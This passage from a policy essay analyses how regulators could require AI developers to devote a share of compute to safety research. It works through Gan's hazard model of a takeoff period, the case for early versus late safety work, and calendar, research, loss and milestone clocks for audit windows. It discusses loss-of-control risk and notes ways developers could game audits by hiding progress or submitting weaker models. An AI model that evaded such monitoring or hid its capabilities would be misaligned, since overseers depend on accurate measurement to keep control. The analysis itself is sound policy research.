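### Averaging the shares instead

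If auditors average the 12 monthly shares instead, January counts as much as December. Three months of pure safety work would satisfy a 25 percent requirement at any time of year, which removes the reward for delay.

This rewards developers for doing their safety work early. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that does its safety work first can pass by spending only 14 percent of the year's chip-hours on it, about a third as much as one that leaves it until last. A drafter who mainly wants safety work to come before capability gains may accept this, but one who wants a guaranteed amount of work should not, because a nominal 25 percent requirement could yield only 14 percent of the year's chip-hours.

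Requiring developers to pass both tests would guarantee the amount of safety work but bring back some of the reward for delaying it. Early work would take 4.8 months to satisfy the total, and late work would take 3 months to satisfy the average.

Shorter windows make the choice less important because compute has less time to grow. At the same growth rate, a developer that can use all its chips needs about 26 days to meet a total-based quarterly test if it does its safety work first, and 20 days if it does that work last. For a 30-day window, the figures are 7.8 and 7.2 days. A drafter can use either method with monthly windows but needs to specify which one applies to an annual window.

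Regulators also have to specify the units of a deficit cap. Suppose they set the cap at 0.75 months of full compute and convert it into a fixed number of chip-hours on the day the rule starts. If compute doubles every six months, a burst that begins that day can last 2.6 months, but one that begins a year later from a zero balance can last only about three weeks. If regulators instead recalculate the cap each day from the developer's current compute, the longest burst is 3.7 months, because the developer built up most of its deficit when it had fewer chips. To keep the limit at exactly 3 months, auditors can add up the daily shortfalls in the safety share and ignore the number of chips, so that each day at zero adds a quarter of a day to the deficit.

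## Judging whether late safety work can replace early work

All these tests, including the deficit cap, let a developer make up for missed safety work later. That is reasonable only if late work protects people about as well as early work would have.

### The same work on three dates

Suppose AI is about to become much more capable, and the advance carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole advance gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of log 4, or about 1.39.

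Suppose, as in Gan's scenario, that a quarter of that hazard comes in the first half of the capability gain and three quarters in the second. The developer has one block of safety work to do, which halves all the hazard that comes after it.

| Date of the safety work | Hazard, first half | Hazard, second half | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 50% |
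| Midpoint | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 58% |
| End | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 75% |

The amount of work is the same in each row, so an average over the whole advance would give the developer the same score each time. But the block at the end achieves nothing, because no hazard is left for it to halve. (If the danger continued after the advance, late work would still be worth something.)

### Gan's model of safety knowledge

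In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, a letter that stood for chip-hours in the averaging formula. Knowledge lowers the hazard from every later model:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Adding log 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves the hazard from then on.

The first term in the bracket, *h*(*F*), is danger that builds up over time. A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions, so every month at a given level of capability adds some hazard. The second term is danger that comes with each capability gain, because training a stronger model is risky in itself. A developer that slows down spreads the same gains over more months, which increases the first kind of danger and leaves the second unchanged. Gan assumes that each term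 accounts for half the hazard at full speed.

Knowledge grows at a rate that depends on the safety share, *s*:

d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × [½ + ½√(*s*/5%)]

Here *σ* is the productivity of safety research. Half of the usual learning, such as what a company learns by studying models it has already deployed, needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns, so a developer that doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent learns only about a fifth faster.

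Nobody has measured *σ*. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, from the same AI Futures Project illustration as the 18-month takeoff period. The project said it was highly uncertain about both figures. In its example, strict limits on risk lower the chance to around 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and calculates a *σ* of 0.086 from that assumption. With this value, a month of research at the usual 5 percent safety share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The developer again starts from the assumed 50–5–45 split of compute.

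All the risk figures below therefore show only what Gan's inputs imply, and they are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Early, steady and late schedules

Gan uses the model to study when a regulator should move compute from customers to safety work, given a fixed total loss to customers. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, so AI advances on the same dates as before.

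If the safety share stays constant, this sacrifice allows 14.8 percent of compute to go to safety research, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and tapers to 5 percent by the midpoint of the capability gain, which lowers the chance to 51 percent. A developer can get most of this improvement by changing the share only once. Giving safety 25.8 percent until AI has made 30 percent of the capability gain, and 5 percent after that, lowers the chance to 52 percent.

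Part of this advantage arises because the company has fewer chips and weaker models early in the takeoff period, so customers lose less when it moves a given share of compute to safety. To isolate the effect of timing, the table compares schedules with the same number of safety chip-hours. The early schedule, which changes once at about month 12, and its 52 percent risk are from Gan. The other risk figures come from solving Gan's equations for this comparison.

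| Schedule | Safety share | Share of all chip-hours over 18 months | Chance of catastrophe, Gan's baseline | Chance if learning depends on the amount of safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25.8% until month 12, then 5% | 14.1% | 52% | 31% |
| Steady | 14.1% throughout | 14.1% | 59% | 36% |
| Late | 5% until month 12, then 21.1% | 14.1% | 69% | 47% |

An auditor who added up chip-hours over the takeoff period would score all three schedules the same, although the late one carries a much higher risk. The late schedule also does little to spare customers, who would lose services worth about 11.3 percent.

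The last column tests an assumption that favors early work. In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety. The company has eight times as many chips by the end, so a late chip-hour is a smaller share of the total and adds less knowledge. If learning depends instead on the amount of safety compute, with the same diminishing returns, the chance of catastrophe is lower under every schedule, but the early schedule's advantage over the late one is almost as large.

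The ranking also stays the same when other inputs change. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a constant share lowers it to 16 percent and Gan's best schedule lowers it to 14. If nine tenths of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability gain, the chance is 57 percent with a constant share and 51 percent with Gan's best schedule. Across all of Gan's versions of the hazard, moving safety work earlier reduced the chance by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with a constant share, with the smallest reduction when the starting risk was 5 percent.

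Under Gan's Proposition 4, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall over time, as long as neither is at a limit. In the baseline, the ratio falls by at least 10 percent a month, because knowledge that arrives later has less hazard left to reduce, while each percentage point of compute becomes more valuable to customers as the company gets more chips and better models. This formal result is narrower than a general rule that safety should come first, and it doesn't compare safety with capability research. In Gan's best schedule, however, safety's share of compute also falls while capability research stays at 50 percent.

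### The case for waiting

Gan's baseline holds *σ* constant, so a month of safety research at a given share adds as much knowledge at the start of the takeoff period as at the end. There are good reasons to doubt this. Researchers who have only weak models must guess how stronger ones will fail. Once they have a stronger model, they can look for failures under controlled conditions and test their fixes. Some of what they learned from weaker models may not apply.

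Stronger models can also do safety research themselves. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives an early version of the argument that developers might use AI to vastly increase the labor spent on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) before AI has the ability and motivation to take over. If that happens, a year of safety research with a strong model could be worth several years without one.

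*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much progress developers could gain from later AI systems. Suppose they get one year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. Even if they lose half the benefit to delays and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, they gain about six extra years of progress. Greenblatt calls this quite optimistic. But if it is even roughly right, safety work done before such systems exist could be a poor use of scarce compute.

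The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the takeoff period, partly because smarter AI might be able to help by then. It also favors a limit on risk because companies could advance quickly while doing so was safe, which would leave more time with capable AI.

How much productivity rises probably depends on the kind of safety work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can check mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith is more optimistic about evaluating automated empirical work, and expects that work to help a great deal with automating the rest. The nine-agent demonstration at Anthropic fits this view, since the agents had a measurable performance gap to close. It provides little evidence about how well AI would do on conceptual problems,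 where a wrong answer can look convincing.

A general rise in research productivity also helps capability research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week of thought and includes a warning that it is uncertain. If it is right, a developer that waits for automated safety researchers will get automated capability researchers first, and will have less calendar time for safety work before each new model.

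In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability gain takes 15.1 months and the second takes 2.9. At a constant safety share, researchers would have to be more than five times as productive during the second half to learn as much as they did in the first. A developer could avoid this by slowing down late in the takeoff period, as the AI Futures Project recommends. The project's argument therefore supports slowing down near the end more than it supports letting a developer skip safety work at the beginning.

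The project also doubts that late work would be enough. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, in response to AI companies' plans, that the project's researchers don't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith separates the question of whether developers can automate alignment research safely from the question of whether they can then do enough of it.

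It is unclear whether companies can automate safety research safely. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that companies are delegating both research and its review to AI agents whose alignment they can't guarantee. A late chip-hour could therefore produce ten times as many results as an early one but less reliable knowledge.

Late work also depends on some early work. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* argues for building the tools for automated safety research now, because developers will otherwise lose time fitting capable systems into real projects once those systems arrive. A developer that did no safety work until then would get less of the speed-up it was waiting for.

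### How much better late work would have to be

The three-date example can show how large a rise in productivity would justify waiting. Suppose late work is *n* times as productive, so the same block produces *n* times as much knowledge. Instead of halving the remaining hazard, it multiplies it by (½)^*n*. If a fraction *p* of the original hazard has already passed, late work matches early work when:

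*p* + (1 − *p*) × (½)^*n* = ½

The table shows the latest date at which more productive work can still match a block of work done at the start, using the path of hazard in Gan's full-speed scenario. At the midpoint of the capability gain, a quarter of the hazard has passed, and work done then has to be about 1.6 times as productive as work done at the start to match it.

| Productivity of late work | Hazard that can pass first | Latest date in the 18 months |
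|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 23% | Month 14.8 |
| 2 times | 33% | Month 15.9 |
| 3 times | 43% | Month 16.6 |
| 10 times | Just under 50% | Month 16.9 |

Based on these numbers, waiting looks better for most of the takeoff period. Only about 11 percent of the hazard falls in the first 12 months, so work at month 12 needs to be just 20 percent more productive to match work at the start. If researchers expect much better tools within the year, an early block of this size is hard to justify on timing alone.

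Near the end, though, higher productivity hardly helps. Raising it from 3 times to 10 times moves the latest date by only about ten days. Once half of the hazard has passed, no amount of later work can match an early block of work that would have halved the whole hazard.

Waiting becomes a mistake sooner when the early block of safety work is larger. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a 12-month pause in which the developer moves all its capability research compute to safety. If the pause came at the start of the takeoff period, the knowledge from it would cut later hazard to about 11 percent of what it would have been. A later pause can't match that once more than 11 percent of the hazard has passed, which happens before month 12.

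### Which assumptions reverse the result

Gan's Proposition 4 comes with an exact condition for its own reversal. The ratio of safety to customer compute should rise instead of fall when:

growth rate of *σ* > *λ*/*A* + *G*/2 − *ρ* + growth in service value from better models

Here *λ* is the current hazard, *A* is the hazard still ahead, *G* is the growth rate of compute and *ρ* is the discount rate. Compute growth and discounting alone set a threshold of 5.5 percent a month, and the other terms raise it. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it must grow by a factor of at least 3.16 over the takeoff period for the ratio to rise at any date. Even then the ratio might not rise, because the first term on the right becomes very large as the remaining hazard approaches zero.

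In the companion paper, Gan tests rising productivity together with knowledge that fades as AI advances. The test looks for the best time for a developer to take the 12-month pause before resuming its original path of capability gains. With constant productivity and lasting knowledge, the best time is the very start, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. Tripling productivity over the takeoff period doesn't change the best time. If half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time moves only to month 2.1, and waiting until then brings almost no benefit.

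When productivity triples and half of the knowledge fades, the best date to start the pause moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. So the two main arguments for waiting are much stronger together than either is alone. Even so, the best pause begins long before the last three months, which are the most dangerous.

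A late pause also carries a risk, because the developer already has a dangerous model while it catches up. Gan values a short pause by multiplying the knowledge it adds per month by the hazard still ahead, then subtracting the hazard of standing still. If all capability research compute moves to safety during the pause, the result is positive at first but turns negative at month 16.7, after which standing still adds more danger than the research removes.

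That last result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because highly capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained at the end keeps protecting people afterwards, so late work becomes more valuable. Gan finds that delaying development late in the takeoff can then be worthwhile. Such a delay can also be worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as capability or compute grows.

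These results make it hard to name one best month for safety work because they depend on how fast productivity rises, how well knowledge carries over to stronger models, and when the danger ends. Nobody has measured any of these well.

### Catch-up before the next capability step

Under all of these variations, safety work done after training a stronger model can make the following model safer, but it cannot lower any risk the developer already took by training the stronger one. Gan similarly proves that a pause can't repair an earlier breach of a monthly limit on hazard.

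In Reed's account of a 2026 interview, the guest explains why this matters more for safety than for capability research. When an experiment produces a weak model, its developers notice and try again, but they might not get a second chance after a serious enough alignment failure.

A developer that owes safety work should catch up before its next capability step, regardless of when the next quarterly test falls. In Gan's model, capability rises smoothly, but real developers often advance in jumps, such as a large training run. A quarterly test doesn't prevent a developer from making such a jump while it still owes safety work.

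Suppose a developer must use 25 percent of its research compute for safety each quarter, and its compute is constant. It does no safety work in January or February, trains a much stronger model in the first week of March, and spends the rest of the month on safety. It ends the quarter at exactly 25 percent, but when it began training the model, it was behind on safety work by half a month of its full research compute.

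If it had to clear the deficit first, it would do only safety work for about 20 days and start the training run around March 21. It would then spend the last two or three days of the quarter on safety. The share would still be 25 percent and the training run would be just as long, but almost all of the safety work would come before the new model.

A safety-effort deficit is less urgent in a quarter when the developer makes no capability step, but it still matters. In Gan's scenario, half of the hazard comes from models already in use, and that half accrues every month whether or not the developer trains anything new.

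Early steps may also be fairly safe. If most of the danger comes late, as Gan assumes, a developer could take several steps in deficit and still catch up in time. But it would have to know in advance which step was the first dangerous one. In the example, a developer that treats every large step as potentially dangerous loses 20 days, which is a small loss if it can't identify the first dangerous step.

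The strongest argument for late work is that some safety research needs the new model, so developers can't do it beforehand. Under this rule, they can do that research after the model exists and before they train the next one, and count it towards the new period's requirement. They shouldn't use it to make up for work they owed before the model existed.

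## Choosing between the calendar and research progress as the clock

If a developer has to clear its deficit before each large training run, its deadlines already depend on its training runs rather than the calendar. Quarterly and annual windows are based on the assumption that AI progresses at a roughly constant rate. If progress speeds up, a rule that uses these windows becomes looser even though its wording stays the same.

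### How a fixed window loosens

The speed-up factor, *a*, is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than in a stated earlier period. A window of *W* months holds as much progress as *aW* months did at the old pace. To keep the rule equally strict, a regulator has to shorten the window:

equally strict window = *W*/*a*

Suppose a regulator chose a rolling quarterly window with a 25 percent share because it could accept a burst of 2.25 months. If AI then advances twice as fast, a developer can make as much progress in that burst as it used to make in 4.5 months. Shortening the window to 1.5 months would limit the burst to about 1.1 months and restore the original strictness. A deficit cap loosens in the same way, so the regulator would have to divide it by *a* too.

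A shorter window limits how far capability research can get ahead of safety work, but it doesn't require more safety work, since the share is still 25 percent. AI may speed up safety research as well, which would help a developer catch up faster, but the developer would still have taken the risks of any model it trained in the meantime.

### How fast progress is now

The most detailed evidence on *a* comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, an AI evaluation group, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according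 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On METR's main published measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. These estimates apply to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader real-world ability.

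Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, but could not publish them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its compute split between capability and safety work before METR reached a conclusion.

Critics have offered other explanations for the faster trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems step by step, mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Anthropic's scores began a similar acceleration in late 2025, so the company may have received the same one-time gain a year later. Epoch AI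 also finds a 90 percent acceleration across the industry starting in April 2024 and roughly links it to the rise of reasoning models.

The shape of the trend is in doubt too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that before METR added unreleased models to the graph, it was valid to see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well.

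Data from OpenAI suggest that the reasoning-model explanation is incomplete. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. Larger training runs might explain the acceleration, but reasoning training can't do so directly, and OpenAI had already been using it since 2024.

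Google DeepMind's account is less clear. According to Decrypt, the lab reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building new AI was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The table converts the numerical estimates into windows that would be as strict as 90 days used to be.

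| Estimate | Speed-up factor | Equally strict window |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 82 days |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 | 64 days |
| dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.63 | 55 days |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 47 days |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 31 days |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 | 13 days |

Most of these rows support a window of one to two months instead of a quarter. The last row differs because it measures loss, and a regulator shouldn't assume that a sevenfold change in loss means a sevenfold change in what models can do.

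### Whether the speed-up will continue

If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one month as it used to make in two, a quarterly averaging window is twice as loose, whether the cause is AI, more compute or a new training method. But the cause matters when a regulator sets the next window. After a one-time speedup, the regulator could halve the window and leave it there. If AI is speeding up its own development, the regulator would have to keep shortening it.

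METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't responsible. Tadepalli argues that accounting for a different input, the compute that researchers use for experiments, brings AI's share below half. The argument rests partly on a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labor to double progress through labor alone, but only twice as much if it also doubled its experiment compute.

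Cotra (2026) reasons in the other direction, from overall progress to researchers' speed, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold, because labor is only one input and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. A drafter should not put that number into *W*/*a*, though, because it describes researchers' work and not the resulting progress.

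METR's assessment has led some forecasters to expect much faster AI progress. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research looks closer, but thinks an intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely than before. AI has doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the strongest version of the objection that a compute shortage would prevent such acceleration. A shortage could still slow progress later.

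In its update, the project infers an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times for November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecaster had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. If a regulator had used those forecasts in August to write a schedule of shrinking windows into law, the schedule would already be behind.

### Gan's research clock

A rule could avoid forecasts by measuring the window in research instead of months. Gan defines a research clock that counts accumulated research capacity. Capacity at any moment is the square root of the compute in capability research, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months in the baseline scenario, so capacity doubles every twelve. At the usual 50 percent research share, the clock's reading after *t* months is:

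research clock = 2^(*t*/12) − 1

The research-progress clock starts at 0, reaches 1 at month 12, and reaches 1.83 at month 18, when the takeoff period ends. If the developer halves its research share, the clock runs at 71 percent of its usual speed and reaches 1.83 at month 22.1. A developer that slows down therefore gets longer windows, which is fair because it makes less progress per month.

The clock leaves out one part of the acceleration. As before, *F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. Stronger models also make research more productive, by a factor of 10^*F*, so the pace of progress is:

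d*F*/d*t* = *c* × 10^*F* × 2^(*t*/12)

The constant *c* makes the takeoff period last 18 months. Dividing both sides by 10^*F* and integrating from the start gives:

1 − 10^(−*F*) = 0.9 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)/(2^1.5 − 1)

At month 0 both sides are 0. At month 18 the right side is 0.9, which gives *F* = 1, as it should. At month 3 the right side is 0.093, so *F* is −log₁₀(0.907), or 4.2 percent. At month 15 the right side is 0.678 and *F* is 49.3 percent, so the other 50.7 percent comes in the last three months.

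| Months | Share of accumulated research capacity | Share of capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| 4–6 | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| 7–9 | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| 10–12 | 17.4% | 11.7% |
| 13–15 | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| 16–18 | 24.6% | 50.7% |

A quarterly window at the end covers 12 times as much capability gain as one at the start. The final window would have to last about four days to be as strict as the first quarterly window.

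The research clock corrects only part of this. If a regulator divides the clock into six equal windows, the first lasts 4.6 months and the last lasts 2.0. The last window still covers 40 percent of the capability gain, compared with 7 percent for the first, because the clock accounts for the number of chips at work but not for how much more each chip achieves with a better model. An auditor can calculate the clock from compute records without testing any models. But the rule would have to assume how research speed depends on compute, and Gan's square root is only one possibility.

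### What safety frameworks already do

AI companies have faced a similar problem in deciding how often to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and their early safety frameworks combined two clocks. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

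By December 2025, nine of twelve published policies covered the timing or frequency of tests, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, kept the fourfold multiple but lengthened the other interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no better measure. At twice the earlier pace, six months now brings about as much progress as a year did before.

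Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency on the same chips doubles its effective compute. A clock based on effective compute adjusts automatically when progress accelerates. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it quadruples in about 7.2 months, and if growth becomes twice as fast, it quadruples in about 3.6 months.

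Measuring only raw compute would miss much of the recent change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration. But someone has to estimate that efficiency, and a developer's own researchers know most about it. A developer that wanted a longer window could understate how much its algorithms had improved. Outside critics would struggle to challenge the estimate because companies treat this information as a trade secret.

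### Points on a capability index

An index of test scores is closer to what regulators care about. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so a quarterly window would cover a rise of 3.5 points. If scores rose 1.9 times as fast, that rise would take about 47 days.

But 3.5 points is close to the size of the measurement error, so an auditor could easily close a window too early or too late. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and its interval for the earlier o1-mini is about five points wide.

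The choice of model version adds to the error. In METR's graph, dprkay noticed pairs of models with the same date, each apparently two versions of the same pretrained model. The two scores in each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace, so a developer could gain that much time by submitting the weaker version.

Companies usually want high scores, and Epoch AI warns that some train their models to do well on particular tests. A rule that closed the window when scores rose would instead give them a reason to keep scores low. They might test a model without its best tools, give it too little time, or delay the tests. Epoch AI also needs at least four test results to score a model, so an unreleased model may have no score while already doing research inside the company.

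Tests become less useful as models solve them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for the skills that matter most to automated AI research. An index clock could therefore become unreliable when progress is fastest.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure of progress that doesn't depend on tests. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5 and suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

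Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast would be valuable in a clock because auditors would have a result before the company finished the later stages of training.

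Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks in using loss for a limit, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can change the measured loss through its training choices or the test format. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. At the pace of 14 points a year, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress, but a loss clock would have barely moved. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

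Using pre-training loss as a limit would stop a developer at a certain loss, while using it as a clock would only end the accounting period there. A clock would be less disruptive, but a developer could lengthen that period by moving work into reinforcement learning or by making its loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

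Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while a limit was in force and save them for later. They still favor the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. A loss clock would not register saved algorithms either, since an algorithm lowers the measured loss only when the company trains a model with it.

Comparing companies is also difficult because each measures loss on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Until one exists, a regulator could base each developer's window on changes in its own loss, but could not set one threshold for everyone.

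By the end of the exchange, neither company was arguing for using loss alone. Pachocki had acknowledged that it omits advances outside pretraining, and Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much development work AI does and how well people can monitor it as to the usual performance measures.

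### New models and milestones

A rule could also end the window each time a developer starts training a new model. This clock has the unusual advantage that the developer knows the date before the capability gain happens. It also handles jumps in capability well, because each large run closes a window no matter how much the resulting model improves.

The weakness of ending the window with each new model is that "new model" is hard to define. A developer might split one large run into several small ones, or keep training an existing model. If only pretraining runs counted, a developer could make a model much stronger through reinforcement learning without ending the window. To prevent all of this, the rule would have to add up all the training compute that went into a model and its later versions.

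Named milestones are easier to explain but much further apart. The proposal for 25 percent of compute by 205 index points uses a milestone to start an obligation. If milestones were used as the clock, a developer could stay in the same window for a year or more. The scenario behind Gan's model has only two milestones, at the beginning and end of the 18 months. Anthropic now measures how much of its AI research is done by AI. A regulator could set more closely spaced milestones on that scale, but the company would be judging its own work.

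People may also recognize a milestone late. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15, which is longer than a quarterly window.

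Anthropic's July 2026 policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A developer's expectations can therefore determine when such a threshold is met, which is useful for an early warning but a poor way to date the end of an accounting period.

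### Whichever comes first

The early safety frameworks paired a progress measure with a number of months. A safety effort obligation could do the same by ending each window after three months or a set amount of progress, whichever comes first. The table tests this rule in Gan's scenario, where one can calculate capability exactly. The set amount is 10 percent of the total capability gain.

| Rule for ending a window | Windows in 18 months | Longest window | Shortest full window | Largest capability gain in one window |
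|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 | 3 months | 3 months | 51% |
| One sixth of the research clock | 6 | 4.6 months | 2.0 months | 40% |
| 10% of the capability gain | 10 | 6.0 months | 10 days | 10% |
| Three months or 10%, whichever comes first | 12 | 3 months | 10 days | 10% |

A progress clock alone gives the developer six months before its first test. The combined rule keeps the three-month limit through month 9 and then shortens the windows as progress speeds up. It requires twice as many tests as the calendar rule, and most of the extra ones come in the last few months.

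Using both clocks deals well with deliberate underperformance. A developer that hides all of its progress stops the research clock, but the calendar still ends the window after three months. With constant compute, the longest burst can't exceed what the calendar rule alone would allow. Noisy measurement also does little harm. If an auditor closes a window early by mistake, this only causes a problem for a developer that has fallen behind, because one that has kept its safety share at 25 percent throughout still passes.

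Late measurement is a more serious weakness. In Gan's scenario, from about month 15, each 10 percent of the gain takes less than a month, and the last month brings 25 percent. If auditors need a month to test a model, the takeoff period could end before they know the window should have closed. The rule would then fall back on the three-month calendar window when that was much too long.

A sudden jump in research progress causes the same problem at any stage. An auditor can measure the jump only after the developer has made it, so closing the averaging window at that point can't make the safety work come before the jump.

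Adding the start of a large training run as a third trigger would fix much of this. The developer in the earlier example, which trained its new model in early March and did the quarter's safety work afterwards, would no longer pass, because its window would close when the run began, with a safety share of zero.

The three triggers also need different people to watch them. Anyone can check the calendar, and an independent tester could track capability with a fixed set of tests that the developer doesn't choose. The developer would have to tell the auditor about a training run before starting it, because if the auditor learns about the run from the compute records two weeks later, the developer may already have the new model.

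## Choosing a window length: continuous, monthly, quarterly or annual

Even a rule that ends each window after a set amount of progress needs a calendar limit, and three months was only an example. A longer limit lets a developer schedule its chips more efficiently but also leaves more room for a burst. The choice depends partly on how much the safety share would vary for a developer that was trying to comply.

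### How much compute use varies

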